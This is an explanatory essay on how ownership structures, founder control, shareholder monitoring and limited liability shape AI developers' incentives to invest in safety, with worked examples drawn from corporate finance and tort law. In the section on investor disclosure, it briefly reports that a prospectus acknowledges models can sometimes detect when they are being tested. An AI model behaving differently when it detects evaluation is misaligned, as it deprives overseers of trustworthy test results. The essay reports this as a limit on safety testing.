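# How ownership shapes monitoring and risk-taking at AI developers

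## Who has a claim on an AI developer

An AI developer is a company that trains the most capable general-purpose AI models. The best-known examples are OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI. Training costs so much that a developer without another profitable business depends on outside money. OpenAI took in about $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 but made an adjusted operating loss of $10.9 billion, according to Interfax-Ukraine's *OpenAI провела інвестраунд на $15 млрд, отримавши оцінку в $1,25 трлн*, citing CNBC. Whoever covers such a loss wants a right to payment in return, and that right is a claim on the company.

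Shareholders, lenders, suppliers with long contracts and employees paid partly in stock all have claims on an AI developer. These claims differ in what they pay and when, so their holders have different incentives. Those who lose money when managers blunder have a reason to monitor them, which means gathering information about their conduct and using it to reward, correct or remove them. Managers may instead get encouragement to gamble from anyone who shares in the winnings but not in most of the losses. Economists developed most of this theory for companies whose mistakes mainly hurt their own investors. It fits AI developers awkwardly because the people who run them warn that their products could do enormous harm to people who have no stake in the company or contract with it.

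### Fixed claims and the residual claim

A fixed claim, such as a lender's, is a right to a set payment that does not grow with profits. A company that borrows $1 billion at 6% interest owes $60 million a year however well or badly it does, and must eventually repay the $1 billion.

A long supply contract has much the same effect. AI developers rent computing capacity years ahead, and many of these contracts require them to pay whether or not they need it. At the end of 2025, Anthropic had $54.6 billion of such commitments that it could not cancel, according to Business Standard's *Anthropic IPO prospectus lays bare deep dependence on Big Tech partners* (2026). By November 2026, its computing commitments of all kinds had reached nearly $900 billion, according to The Korea Times' *Anthropic tops SpaceX with record $2 trillion Nasdaq debut*.

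Shareholders hold the residual claim, the right to whatever is left after the company has paid everyone with a fixed claim. This claim has no guaranteed minimum and no cap. Shareholders can collect through dividends, which the directors choose to pay out of profits, or by selling their shares at a higher price.

Limited liability, on the other hand, caps shareholders' losses at what they paid for their shares, whatever the company owes. Anthropic sold shares to the public at $83 each in November 2026. A person who bought one can lose at most $83, and creditors could not collect more from that person even if Anthropic someday owed a trillion dollars that it did not have.

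Employees usually hold both kinds of claim, a fixed one through salary and a residual one through stock pay. Stock pay comes either as shares that the employee receives after staying for an agreed time or as options, which are rights to buy shares later at a price set today. An option is worth nothing unless the share price rises above the set price. OpenAI's stock pay came to $2.6 billion in the third quarter of 2026, according to Interfax-Ukraine. The Chinese developer DeepSeek took outside investors for the first time in June 2026. CIW's *DeepSeek gave Beijing the only outside vote* attributes this largely to DeepSeek's need to put a price on its shares, so that it could offer staff options they would value and stop rivals from hiring them away.

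Some claims fall between the two kinds. Much of Amazon's investment in Anthropic is in convertible notes, which remain loans unless Amazon exchanges them for shares. Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic’s New IPO Filing Shows Amazon, Google Will Own Over A Quarter* put Amazon's stake at 14.7% after the public sale and at 23.8% if Amazon exchanged every note. Microsoft owns shares in OpenAI and reportedly also receives 20% of OpenAI's revenue, under a capped agreement that runs to 2030. A claim on revenue grows with sales even when the developer makes no profit. Infobae's *Microsoft recibió USD 10.000 millones de OpenAI en un trimestre* (2026) attributes the 20% figure to TechCrunch, and neither company has confirmed it.

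Amazon and Microsoft also sell computing to the developers they partly own, so each holds both a residual claim and a supplier's fixed claim. A shareholder's lenders can also have a financial interest in how well a developer does, without holding any claim on it. The Japanese investment group SoftBank, which owns 13% of OpenAI, sold $11.1 billion of high-yield bonds in September 2026 to help pay for its stake, according to CNA's *SoftBank completes final phase of $30 billion investment in OpenAI*.

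### A worked example

Suppose everything a company has, including its prospects, would sell for $100 billion, and the company owes lenders and suppliers $60 billion. If its owners wound it up today, the lenders and suppliers would receive $60 billion and the shareholders would receive the remaining $40 billion.

If the company's value doubles to $200 billion, the lenders and suppliers still receive only the $60 billion they were promised, and the shareholders' part rises from $40 billion to $140 billion. If the value falls to $40 billion, the lenders and suppliers take all of it and are still $20 billion short. The shareholders get nothing, but because of limited liability they don't have to cover the shortfall.

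If the company is worth V and owes D under fixed claims, the holders of those claims receive the smaller of V and D. The shareholders receive V − D, or zero if that is negative.

The two groups will therefore view the same gamble differently. Suppose a project is equally likely to leave the company worth $200 billion or $40 billion. The average value of the shareholders' claim rises from $40 billion to $70 billion, while the average payment to lenders and suppliers falls from $60 billion to $50 billion. Economists call it risk shifting when a company chooses a riskier course because the gains go to shareholders while others bear much of the loss. This gamble may be sensible, because it raises the company's average value to $120 billion. But shareholders can gain even from gambles that lower the company's average value.

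In the last case, the company is again worth $100 billion and owes lenders and suppliers the same $60 billion, but one of its products has injured people who had no part in the bargain, and a court awards them $500 billion. Claims now total $560 billion against assets of $100 billion, and insolvency law decides who is paid first. If the lenders and suppliers come first, they get $60 billion and the injured people get $40 billion. If the injured people come first, they get the whole $100 billion. If everybody shares in proportion to their claims, each claim yields just under 18 cents on the dollar, which gives the injured people about $89 billion and the lenders and suppliers about $11 billion.

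| Company's worth and debts | Lenders and suppliers receive | Shareholders receive | Injured outsiders receive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worth $100bn, owes $60bn | $60bn | $40bn | No one injured |
| Worth $200bn, owes $60bn | $60bn | $140bn | No one injured |
| Worth $40bn, owes $60bn | $40bn | $0 | No one injured |
| Worth $100bn, owes $60bn plus $500bn in damages | $0 to $60bn | $0 | $40bn to $100bn |

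Whatever the order of payment, at least $400 billion of the court's award to the injured people goes unpaid. The shareholders lose $40 billion, the same amount they would have lost if the award had been $40 billion, so the other $460 billion of harm does not affect their return. The example also understates the likely shortfall, because it assumes that the company is still worth $100 billion after the accident. Much of an AI developer's value to investors comes from hoped-for future profits, and a disaster would probably destroy a good part of that value just when people needed the money.

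### The right to profits and the right to control

An ordinary share gives its holder part of the residual claim and a vote. Votes are the usual source of control rights, the power to elect directors and decide major matters. In the simplest company each share has one vote, so the people with the most to gain or lose also have the most say. But founders can separate control from the residual claim, and at AI developers they nearly always have.

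Anthropic created five classes of share. Two give their holders part of the company's value and the other three give only control, according to Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic IPO*. Amazon and Google together own 28.4% of Anthropic's stock, all of it non-voting. The seven founders own about 10%, but one special share with no financial value gives them 50.1% of the vote on general matters, according to Financial Express. A separate trust elects and can remove most of the directors.

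DeepSeek's arrangement is even more lopsided. It raised about 51 billion yuan, roughly $7.4 billion, in its first outside round. Tencent, the Chinese internet group, invested 10 billion yuan and got no vote, while China's state fund for AI investment put in about 1 billion yuan and got one. The Standard's *China's DeepSeek closes over US$7 billion funding with unusual deal structure* reports that the commercial investors had to put their money in a partnership managed by DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, and may not sell for five years. That account originated with the technology news site The Information, and Reuters could not confirm it at the time. Yicai Global's *China's DeepSeek Adds Multiple Industrial, Financial Investors in New Fundraiser* (2026) describes registry records from November showing that investors in the second round also came in through a separate investment platform.

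A nonprofit foundation controls OpenAI's business. OpenAI's *Our structure* put the foundation's stake at 26% in October 2025. Like Anthropic, the business is a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company whose directors must by law balance profit, a stated public purpose and the interests of those it affects. SpaceX, Elon Musk's rocket company, acquired xAI on February 2, 2026. Musk controls SpaceX through shares with ten votes each, according to SpaceX's *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026).

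The table sets out the position as of December 2026, with dates where a figure is older.

| Developer | Who owns it | Who controls it | Sources |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | OpenAI Foundation 26% (October 2025), Microsoft 24% (September 2026), SoftBank 13% (October 2026), employees and other investors | OpenAI Foundation, which appoints every director and can replace them at any time | OpenAI, Infobae, CNA |
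| Anthropic | Amazon 14.7%, Google 13.7%, seven founders about 10%, then funds, employees and the public | The founders on general votes; the Long-Term Benefit Trust for most board seats | Asianet Newsable, The Korea Times, Financial Express |
| xAI, inside SpaceX | SpaceX's shareholders, including Musk | Musk | SpaceX |
| Google DeepMind, inside Alphabet | Alphabet's shareholders | Founders Larry Page and Sergey Brin, with just over half the votes | Voting power as of 2025 |
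| Meta | Meta's shareholders | Founder Mark Zuckerberg, with about three-fifths of the votes | Voting power as of 2025 |
| DeepSeek | Liang, the state AI fund, and commercial investors through partnerships | Liang, with roughly 84% at the first outside round; the state fund also votes | CIW, The Standard, Yicai Global |

The OpenAI percentages come from different months and do not add up neatly. When a company issues new shares, existing holders own a smaller part of it. Microsoft's stake was about 27% in October 2025, 25% in June 2026 and 24% in September. Microsoft gave no reason for the latest drop, but new shares are the likely cause. The foundation's 26% has presumably shrunk too, though it remains a very large holding. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Foundation Held About $167 Billion in OpenAI Equity and Share Rights* (2026) gives its value at the end of 2025.

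At every developer in the table except DeepSeek, outsiders supplied most of the capital and accepted that they could not dismiss the person or body in charge. Liang's hedge fund paid for everything at DeepSeek until 2026. An AI developer therefore may not do what its investors want. They still have some influence, because a developer that needs more money next year has to keep them willing to provide it.

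Some AI developers can be owned only through a parent company. An investor who wants a stake in Google DeepMind has to buy shares in Alphabet, which also has search advertising and cloud computing businesses. Similarly, xAI's owners now also own rocket and satellite businesses. For these investors, AI is one source of gain and loss among several, whereas returns on Anthropic shares depend mostly on AI.

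### The listings of 2026

Until 2026, members of the public who wanted a stake in an AI developer had to buy shares in a large technology group. OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI raised their money privately from venture funds, wealthy individuals, governments and other companies. Two of the three have since held an initial public offering (IPO), in which a company first sells shares to the general public. Anyone can then trade those shares on an exchange.

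SpaceX, which includes xAI, was the first to go public, in June. It raised more than $85 billion and reached a valuation of $1.77 trillion on its first trading day, according to The Decoder's *Altman won't go public for less than $1 trillion* (2026). The shares then fell from a high of $202 to $153 within the month.

Anthropic followed on November 19, selling 980 million shares at $83 each, above its initial range of $70 to $78, and raising $81.3 billion. Euronews' *Anthropic shares open 34% above IPO price in Nasdaq debut* (2026) called this the largest IPO in history. SpaceX's total was higher, at $85 billion, but probably includes the extra shares that the banks running a sale may buy afterwards. If Anthropic's banks use the same option in full, its total will reach $93.5 billion. Seven technology companies, including Google, Microsoft and the chipmaker Nvidia, bought another $26 billion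 of shares in a private sale at the same time. Trading opened at $111.50, which valued Anthropic at about $2 trillion, and the price had slipped to around $99 later that day. The Korea Times described Anthropic as the first frontier AI company on a public exchange, which is fair only if the phrase excludes companies with other large businesses, since Alphabet, Meta and SpaceX were already listed.

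OpenAI has stayed private. It sent US regulators a confidential draft of its prospectus in June, but in September its chief executive, Sam Altman, ruled out a listing in 2026 (Garfinkle, 2026, *Sam Altman says OpenAI’s IPO window has been pushed to 2027*). Private investors have continued to fund it. In March, OpenAI (2026) announced commitments of $122 billion at a valuation of $852 billion. On November 6 it received about $11 billion more at a valuation of $1.25 trillion, according to Nairametrics' *OpenAI secures $11 billion in fresh funding at $1.25 trillion valuation* (2026). It had hoped for at least $30 billion at $1.4 trillion but cut the target after gauging investor demand.

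A listing changes who holds the residual claim. Shares pass from a few dozen funds and several thousand employees to pension savers, day traders and index funds, which buy shares in nearly every company in a market without choosing among them. The research firm Intropic expects that by the end of the year index funds will have bought up to 30% of the shares Anthropic offered. A listing also produces a public price every trading day and obliges the company to publish its accounts. SpaceX and Anthropic both raised money without giving up control. They set their voting rules before selling shares to the public, and the buyers accepted those rules.

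### Losses that fall on people without a claim

An outside loss is harm to people who have no contract with the company and no share in it. Economists call this a negative externality, and the usual example is a factory that pollutes a river other people drink from. Most companies cause some outside losses, and most of these are small enough that the company could pay for them if a court ordered it to. Here, a catastrophic failure is an event in which an AI developer's models cause, or help someone else cause, outside losses far larger than the company could pay.

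The heads of the companies describe such events themselves. Altman told Fortune in September 2026 that it would be unacceptable to take a 10% chance "of killing everybody by the end of the decade". Financial Express' *Sam Altman calls 2026 an ‘ill-advised moment’ for OpenAI IPO, eyes 2027* (2026) also reproduced his remark that companies must not risk losing control of the future to AI. Anthropic warned buyers of its shares that AI could behave unpredictably and advance faster than the means of overseeing it. OpenAI and Anthropic have also long named a more limited danger in their safety policies, that a model could help someone make a biological or chemical weapon.

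An attack with a biological weapon might kill thousands of people but leave the courts, the company and its shareholders in place. As in the last row of the payment example, survivors could sue, but the company could not pay them, and its owners would lose no more than the value of their shares. If AI killed everybody, there would be no payments to divide. Shareholders, lenders and employees would die too, so they do have something at stake. But they stand to lose the same thing as everyone else, while they alone would receive the profits from taking the risk, so their shares give them an extra incentive to take it with no matching incentive to avoid it.

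Owners still have reason to be careful, because many precautions protect both the company and outsiders. Securing models against theft protects a developer's most valuable property and keeps the models from people who might use them as weapons. Models that behave unpredictably lose customers well before they cause a disaster. Even an owner who thinks only of money would therefore pay for a good deal of safety. But owners have less reason to pay for precautions that help only in the rare case where the harm exceeds everything the claimants could lose. The question is whether the incentives that claims create extend to losses the claimants do not bear and, where they fall short, whether a different owner, charter or liability rule could extend them.

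## How shareholders monitor managers, and where monitoring fails

Owners have reason to want precautions that protect the company, but managers decide which precautions it takes. Owners' incentives matter only if owners can find out what managers are doing and make them change it. Economists have long argued that this role naturally belongs to whoever holds the residual claim, the right to what is left after the company has paid everyone else.

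### Why the residual claimant does the watching

Armen Alchian and Harold Demsetz gave the classic argument in *Production, Information Costs, and Economic Organization* (1972). They imagined two men lifting heavy cargo into trucks. Anyone can count the loaded crates, but not see from the total how hard each man lifted. Each man bears the full burden of his own effort but gets only part of the result, so both slack. The team can appoint someone to watch, adjust pay and dismiss slackers, but the watcher can slack too. Alchian and Demsetz proposed paying the lifters fixed wages and letting the watcher keep whatever is left. The watcher then needs no supervisor, because he collects every dollar that better watching adds.

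That monitor is one person who works on site and holds the whole residual claim, whereas in a listed company the claim is shared by millions of people who have never seen the premises. Alchian and Demsetz recognised this difference. They thought of shareholders in large companies mainly as investors, and expected rival managers who wanted the top jobs to do much of the monitoring.

Jensen and Meckling (1976), in *Theory of the Firm*, worked out what happens when the person running a company sells part of their equity in it. Suppose a founder owns all of a company worth $100 million. She considers having it buy a $5 million jet, which would add nothing to profits but would give her pleasure she values at $2 million. As sole owner, she would bear the full $5 million cost, so she doesn't buy it.

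Now suppose she sells 90% of the shares and stays on as manager. The jet still costs the company $5 million, but her 10% share of that cost is only $500,000, so she buys it. A manager who owns a fraction *a* of the company bears *a* dollars of every company dollar she spends on herself, so she will approve any perk worth more to her than *a* times its cost.

Investors can anticipate the jet purchase. If they expected no jet, they would pay $90 million for their 90%. Since they expect one, they value the company at $95 million and pay $85.5 million. The founder ends up with $85.5 million in cash, shares worth $9.5 million and $2 million of pleasure from the jet, or $97 million in all. She had $100 million before, so she bears the whole net loss of $3 million, while the buyers' shares are worth what they paid.

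She would therefore gain from convincing buyers in advance that there will be no jet. If a $1 million audit convinces them, she ends up with $99 million. Jensen and Meckling define agency cost as the sum of what owners spend on monitoring, what managers spend on assurances, and the value still lost because managers' decisions differ from those the owners would want. The audit cuts the founder's agency cost from $3 million, net of her enjoyment of the jet, to $1 million. This is why companies agree to audits and reporting before any law requires them.

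Jensen and Meckling thought a manager's small stake probably did more harm by reducing her effort to find profitable new ventures than by encouraging her to spend company money on luxuries. Their list of things managers enjoy at the company's expense also includes charitable giving. By the same reasoning, a manager who spends more on safety research than the company gets back, because she worries about people outside it, is taking a perk. Because agency cost measures only what the owners lose, a high agency cost at an AI developer could mean that its managers are reckless, or that they are more careful than shareholders would like.

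Dispersed shareholders have advantages that make up for some of this cost. They can supply far more capital than one owner could, and each can spread the risk over many companies. *Separation of Ownership and Control* (Fama and Jensen, 1983) argues that companies run by people who bear little of the financial result of their decisions survive because managers propose and carry out decisions, while someone else approves them and checks the results. At the top, the board of directors does the approving and checking, and it can hire, pay and dismiss the chief executive.

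Fama and Jensen also predicted that when the same few people both manage and approve decisions, they should hold most of the residual claim themselves, as in a family business, because outside investors would have little protection. Founder-controlled AI developers don't fit this prediction neatly, because they combine both powers but still sell the residual claim to the public.

### What monitoring costs one shareholder

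Suppose a shareholder has $10,000 in a developer worth $1.5 trillion, and that an investigation costing $1 million would raise the company's value by 1%. Shareholders together would gain $15 billion, but this shareholder's stake would rise by only $100. Only someone with more than $100 million in the company would profit from paying for the investigation alone, and even they would gain more if somebody else paid. Economists call this the free-rider problem, and it affects every means shareholders have of influencing managers.

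Voting well on directors takes hours of reading, and a small shareholder's votes almost never change the result. To replace directors against the board's wishes, a challenger has to nominate rivals and campaign for them. The investment firm Trian expected to spend about $25 million on its unsuccessful campaign for two seats on Disney's board in 2024. A bidder can instead buy enough shares to elect a new board, which Fama and Jensen regarded as investors' last resort. Few bidders could afford to do this at a company worth more than $1 trillion.

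Shareholder proposals are a relatively cheap way to monitor managers. Under a rule that the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US markets regulator, adopted in 2020, a person who had held $2,000 of shares for three years could put a proposal on the company's ballot, and the company would distribute it to all the other shareholders. But someone still has to research the subject and win support, and small shareholders mostly leave that work to pension funds, unions, religious investors and campaigning investment firms. Most proposals are also advisory, so directors may ignore one even if it wins a majority of votes.

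Shareholders can also sue directors for failing to oversee the company. Delaware, the legal home of most large American companies, has the best-developed law on this. These suits are called Caremark claims, after a 1996 ruling about a health care company that had paid about $250 million over its payments to doctors. Delaware's supreme court settled the test in *Stone v. Ritter* (2006). Shareholders must show more than carelessness, either that the directors made no real attempt to set up a system for reporting problems to the board, or that they had one and knowingly ignored the problems reported through it.

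Courts rarely let shareholders sue directors for failing to oversee a company until *Marchand v. Barnhill* (2019). Three people had died after eating ice cream from Blue Bell, which had sold products contaminated with listeria. Its board had no committee for food safety and no regular schedule for discussing it, and the court let the suit proceed. In 2021 a lower court let Boeing's shareholders proceed with a similar suit after two crashes of the 737 MAX killed 346 people. That case settled for $237.5 million.

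The suits are derivative, meaning a shareholder sues on the company's behalf and the company receives the money. Boeing's settlement came to about 40 cents a share. The victims' families received none of it and had to bring their own claims. Lawyers usually work for a percentage of the recovery, so suing costs a small shareholder little. As a result, though, lawyers largely decide which failures to pursue.

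An AI developer's board that never discussed whether its models could help someone build a weapon would look much like Blue Bell's. But food and aircraft makers already had to follow detailed safety rules. Delaware's judges have been much less willing to hold directors liable for lawful business risks that turned out badly, and in 2009 they rejected such a claim over Citigroup's mortgage losses. A Caremark suit against an AI developer would therefore be strongest where a statute already imposes safety duties. California's 2025 law on frontier AI creates such duties for boards to oversee by requiring large developers to publish a safety framework and report serious incidents.

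A dissatisfied shareholder can also sell, which costs little beyond tax and a trading fee. One small sale doesn't affect the managers, but if many people sell, the share price falls. Managers' stock pay then loses value, and the company has to sell a larger stake to raise new money. For this reason, Fama and Jensen saw the share price as a form of outside monitoring. This pressure requires no votes or lawsuits, but it does require informed shareholders who are able to sell. Index funds, for example, can't drop a company merely because they dislike its managers.

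Anthropic shows how quickly pressure from investors can weaken. It had $131.8 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of September 2026, with $69.8 billion of its computing and other commitments due within a year, according to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026). Its public share sale in November raised roughly $79 billion more. It will probably need investors again eventually, because its total commitments are near $900 billion, but for now a lower share price would not stop it from paying its bills. Some of the holders likely to know most about the company also can't sell most of their shares yet, because the founders and anyone with more than 0.5% agreed to keep them for up to a year.

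### What founder control removes

SpaceX, which owns xAI, sold Class A shares to the public. Each carries one vote, while each Class B share carries ten. Before the offering, Elon Musk held 12.3% of Class A and 93.6% of Class B, which gave him 85.1% of all votes, according to investingLive (2026). The sale of new Class A shares will have reduced that figure somewhat. In an earlier letter described by Fortune (2026), overseers of several investment funds said Musk had 79% of the votes and 42% of the equity.

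The table compares the terms in SpaceX's June prospectus with what shareholders of a large US company without a controlling owner could ordinarily expect.

| Shareholders' protection | Ordinary arrangement | SpaceX |
|---|---|---|
| Electing directors | One vote per share | Class B holders alone elect 51% of the board; both classes elect the rest, with ten votes for each Class B share |
| Removing the chief executive | The board can do it | Only Class B holders can remove Musk |
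| Independent directors | A majority of the board, and everyone on the pay committee | No such requirement, because SpaceX is a "controlled company" |
| Making a proposal | $2,000 of shares held for three years | 3% of voting shares held for six months; the proposer must also seek support from holders of 67% of the votes |
| Suing on the company's behalf | Open to small holders | Only holders with 3% of the shares, alone or as a group |
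| Suing over misleading statements | Class action in court | Individual claims only, in a Texas business court or, failing that, usually arbitration; no jury |

At SpaceX's $1.77 trillion valuation in June, 3% of the company was worth about $53 billion. Shareholders who together held that much still could not reach 67% of the votes without approaching Musk. The ban on class actions matters most to small investors, because class actions let thousands of people share one set of lawyers. Someone who lost $3,000 would be foolish to sue alone, and SpaceX told buyers that a claim could cost more than they recovered. In Bloomberg Government's *SpaceX Maps Texas Strategy to Dodge Securities Class Actions* (2026), a sceptic of shareholder arbitration described the rules as federal securities litigation with only the class action missing.

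The rule on dismissing Musk is unusual even among founder-controlled companies, where the board can normally vote to remove a founder before the founder replaces the board. Lucian Bebchuk of Harvard Law School called SpaceX's provision "not common", according to Miami Herald's *SpaceX filing grants Elon Musk unprecedented governance control*. The voting structure also has no expiry date, according to National Law Review. Musk's control may even grow, because Class B shares generally convert to Class A when sold, so he holds a larger share of the remaining Class B stock as other holders sell.

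Musk is also chairman and chief technical officer. In Fama and Jensen's terms, the person who proposes and carries out SpaceX's decisions also chooses the people who approve and check them. Fama and Jensen warned against reading too much into a dominant chief executive, who may simply be good at working with the board, noting that boards regularly dismiss executives who had seemed untouchable. That reassurance doesn't apply to SpaceX, because its board can't dismiss Musk.

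Musk's large stake is a better argument for trusting him with control. With 42% of the equity, he would bear 42 cents of every dollar SpaceX wasted, whereas Anthropic's seven founders, who together own about 10%, would bear only about 10 cents of every dollar Anthropic wasted. But this argument applies only to losses that fall on SpaceX alone. Musk also runs Tesla, which is developing AI software and a chip-making project with SpaceX. A deal that favours Tesla could cost SpaceX's other shareholders more than it costs him. SpaceX's charter also lets him own businesses that compete with it.

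Investors bought the shares anyway. Jensen and Meckling's reasoning implies that they paid less because they were giving up protections, and that the existing owners bore the difference. This can't be checked, because nobody can observe what SpaceX shares would have sold for under ordinary voting rules. Buyers may have demanded a discount, or they may have thought Musk's control was worth paying for.

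Meta and Alphabet have had listed shares and controlling founders for much longer, so their votes show what happens when outside shareholders disagree with a founder. In 2024 the investment firm Arjuna Capital asked both companies to report on the risk that their generative AI would spread false information. Each proposal won roughly 17% of the votes. Mark Zuckerberg controls about three-fifths of Meta's votes, so at least two-fifths of the votes cast by other shareholders must have supported the proposal. The proportion was probably nearer half, since many small holders don't vote. At Alphabet, where Larry Page and Sergey Brin have just over half the votes, the same calculation gives at least a third.

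A union federation's proposal for a report on Apple's use of AI also failed that year, with a little over a third of the vote. Apple has no founder with extra votes, so founder control was not the only obstacle to such proposals. These results also don't show that outside shareholders would support expensive precautions, because a report costs a company of that size almost nothing. Shareholders have not faced a comparable vote on whether to delay a profitable model to protect third parties.

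### What investors can see of safety

Shareholders can't object to a risk they don't know about, and much of what they know comes from the prospectus, the document a company must publish before selling shares to the public. According to Mint, risk factors took up 93 of the 335 pages in Anthropic's prospectus and 38 of more than 250 in SpaceX's. Anthropic told buyers that advanced AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity".

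The page counts are a poor guide to how much investors learned. US law requires companies to list material risks, and a company that has warned of a danger is harder to sue if it occurs, so lawyers have reason to add pages. A few specific admissions are more useful. Anthropic warned that insurers, perhaps even the whole industry combined, might lack the capacity to cover a catastrophic AI incident, according to CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*. In a September draft, it also acknowledged that models can sometimes detect when it is testing them, which limits what the tests reveal. Even an investor who saw every test result would therefore share some of the company's uncertainty.

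Anthropic's draft IPO filing did not disclose how much the company spends on safety research, Wang and Soni (2026) reported for Reuters in *Anthropic warns AI may pose 'existential risks to humanity' in IPO filing*. Anthropic described safety work as "resource-intensive" and its returns as unclear. It had separately reported that about 6% of the computing power it used for AI research went to safety in a sample week in July. That figure covers only one week, leaves out staff, and depends on what Anthropic counts as safety work. The draft did give the total cost of computing, which was $7.33 billion in 2025, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic warns of AI's 'existential risk' to humans in its IPO filing* (2026). Investors could track that total from year to year but could not tell whether safety's share of it was growing or shrinking.

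A company selling shares may also want to look less cautious than it is. The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, read the October prospectus closely and concluded that Anthropic was playing down both the danger and its willingness to make real sacrifices for safety, in order to sound as much like a normal company as it could. This is one commentator's judgement, but the motive is plausible, since investors who expect costly delays should pay less for the shares.

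The main complaint about SpaceX's disclosure was that it left out the departures of xAI's co-founders. Most of them left between February and late March 2026, around the time SpaceX bought the company, and Musk wrote publicly that xAI was "being rebuilt from the foundations up". Bloomberg Government's *SpaceX IPO Filing Draws Investor Scrutiny Over xAI Omissions* (2026) reports that SOC Investment Group, which advises union-affiliated pension funds, told the SEC that the prospectus mentioned neither the departures nor Musk's statement. SOC owned no SpaceX shares and had already criticised the company's governance, but an investor trying to judge how competently xAI handles dangerous models would want to know that most of its co-founders had left.

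### Whose losses shareholders watch for

Better disclosure and equal votes would make managers serve shareholders more faithfully, but would protect people outside the company only where their interests match those of shareholders. Anthropic's prospectus, for example, describes harm to the public and then explains that the resulting backlash or regulation "could adversely affect our business". A prospectus is supposed to explain risks to the business because its readers are deciding whether to buy shares. Trevor Noren of the investment research firm Sage Road Research told the Los Angeles Times that the effect of misbehaving models on Anthropic's ability to grow was a more immediate issue than any threat to humanity.

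Suppose a safety test costs $50 million and would save the company $10 million in expected losses and outsiders $500 million. A manager who owns 10% of the company loses $4 million by running it, but she may run it anyway because she doesn't want people to get hurt. The shareholders as a group lose $40 million. If they cared only about their returns, could see everything and had full control, they would make her cancel the test.

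Weak shareholder control can therefore protect the public when the person in charge is conscientious. When Anthropic listed, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised to take as long as necessary to be confident that its systems were safe, and not to "bend to either business or political pressure", according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO*. Public shareholders can't outvote the founders or the trust that elects most of the board, so they can't make Amodei break that promise or vote him out if he does. A less scrupulous manager with the same freedom could skip even a test that would have paid for itself.

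## Why limited liability weakens the incentive to prevent very large losses

If a court made the company compensate everyone it hurt, the $50 million safety test would save it $510 million, and even shareholders who cared only about money would then insist on it. Liability can therefore make owners treat outside losses as their own. But because of limited liability, this works only up to what the company itself can pay.

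Shavell (1986), in *The Judgment Proof Problem*, analysed how this ceiling changes behaviour. A person or company is judgment-proof if it cannot pay the full damages a court could award. Someone with $30,000 would lose everything to either a $30,000 award or a $100,000 award, so they have no more reason to avoid an accident that would bring the larger one. Shavell also considered an electricity company with $100 million in assets that was planning a nuclear plant that could do billions of dollars of damage. The company might build the plant when it shouldn't, or build it and spend too little on safety.

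### How much a company spends on care

Suppose a company spends x on care, which leaves a chance p(x) of a disaster that would do harm H. More care lowers the chance, but each extra dollar lowers it by less than the one before. The cost to society is the spending plus the average harm:

x + p(x)H

This total is lowest when one more dollar of care would prevent exactly one dollar of average harm. If the most the company can lose is A, it minimises something else:

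x + p(x) · min(H, A)

Here min(H, A) is the smaller of H and A. A company that could pay for all the harm would make the same choice as society. A company that couldn't would benefit less than society from each reduction in risk, so it would stop spending on prevention sooner.

The numbers in this example are invented. A disaster would do $20 trillion of harm, about the value of 1.5 million lives at the roughly $13 million per life that US regulators use to weigh safety rules. The developer would lose $1.5 trillion, which is between OpenAI's latest valuation and Anthropic's. If the developer spends nothing on care, the chance of disaster is 2%, and each $1 billion it spends cuts the remaining chance by about 63%. The chance of disaster is therefore p(x) = 2% × e^(−x), where x is spending on care in billions of dollars.

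On this curve, the rate at which extra spending on care lowers the chance, per $1 billion spent, equals the chance itself. Society should therefore keep spending until the chance falls to 1 in 20,000, because the harm is $20,000 billion, but the company stops at 1 in 1,500 because it can lose only $1,500 billion.

| Whose choice | Loss counted | Spending on care | Chance of disaster left | Average harm left |
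|---|---|---|---|---|
| Society | $20tn | $6.0bn | 0.005% | $1bn |
| Company certain to be held liable | $1.5tn | $3.4bn | 0.067% | $13bn |
| Company that expects to be held liable one time in ten | $150bn on average | $1.1bn | 0.67% | $133bn |

By stopping early, the company saves $2.6 billion and leaves society with about $12 billion more harm on average.

The last row matters because victims have to prove who harmed them. If someone used several AI models to plan an attack, a court might not be able to tell which of them made the difference. Economists have called this the "disappearing defendant" problem, and Dari-Mattiacci and Mangan, in *Upgrading the Theory of Tort Law Failures*, argue for keeping it separate from the inability to pay. Here, limited wealth cuts the loss that the company counts from $20 trillion to $1.5 trillion, and the chance of escaping liability cuts it further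 to $150 billion.

Whatever the curve, a company that can lose less than the harm it might do never spends more than society would want, and it usually spends less. The size of the gap depends on the curve, which nobody has measured for AI. If the chance were instead 2% divided by (1 + x), so that extra care lost its effect more slowly, society would spend $19 billion and leave a 0.1% chance, while the company would spend $4.5 billion and leave a 0.37% chance. The gap in spending would be much wider than before, but the company's risk would be less than four times society's instead of 13 times.

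The example also assumes that a company can buy care in small amounts. If a single $2 billion precaution removed the whole risk, the company would buy it, because it would lose $30 billion on average without any care. The precaution would be worth up to $400 billion to society. A ceiling on losses therefore does the most damage where precautions are very expensive or remove only the last small part of a risk.

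Shavell proved that a company with very little to lose may take no care at all. On the original curve, this happens to any company with $50 billion or less at stake, because even its first dollar of care would save it less than a dollar. *Spreading the Risk of Scalable Legal Services* (2026) applies the same reasoning to the smaller harms caused by bad legal advice from AI. Many providers of this advice are young companies that could not pay for the damage it might do.

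The example so far has assumed strict liability, under which the company must pay for any harm it causes. Under the more common negligence rule, it pays only if it took less care than the court requires. Shavell showed that negligence gives a company that can't pay for all the harm it might cause a stronger incentive to take care, because meeting the standard removes its liability altogether. If courts required the full $6.0 billion of care, the company in the example would still fall short, because spending $3.4 billion on care and risking its $1.5 trillion would cost it only $4.4 billion on average. But a company with more than about $7.4 trillion at stake would meet the standard, even though it could not pay for $20 trillion of harm. This result requires courts to know how much care is enough, which is hard when developers themselves disagree about how to make their models safe.

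Shavell treated care as effort rather than money to avoid a complication he considered unimportant. A company bankrupted by a disaster would have lost the money it spent on care anyway, so each dollar of care costs the company slightly less than a dollar on average. At a 0.067% chance of disaster, the difference is less than a tenth of a cent per dollar.

### Which projects a company takes on

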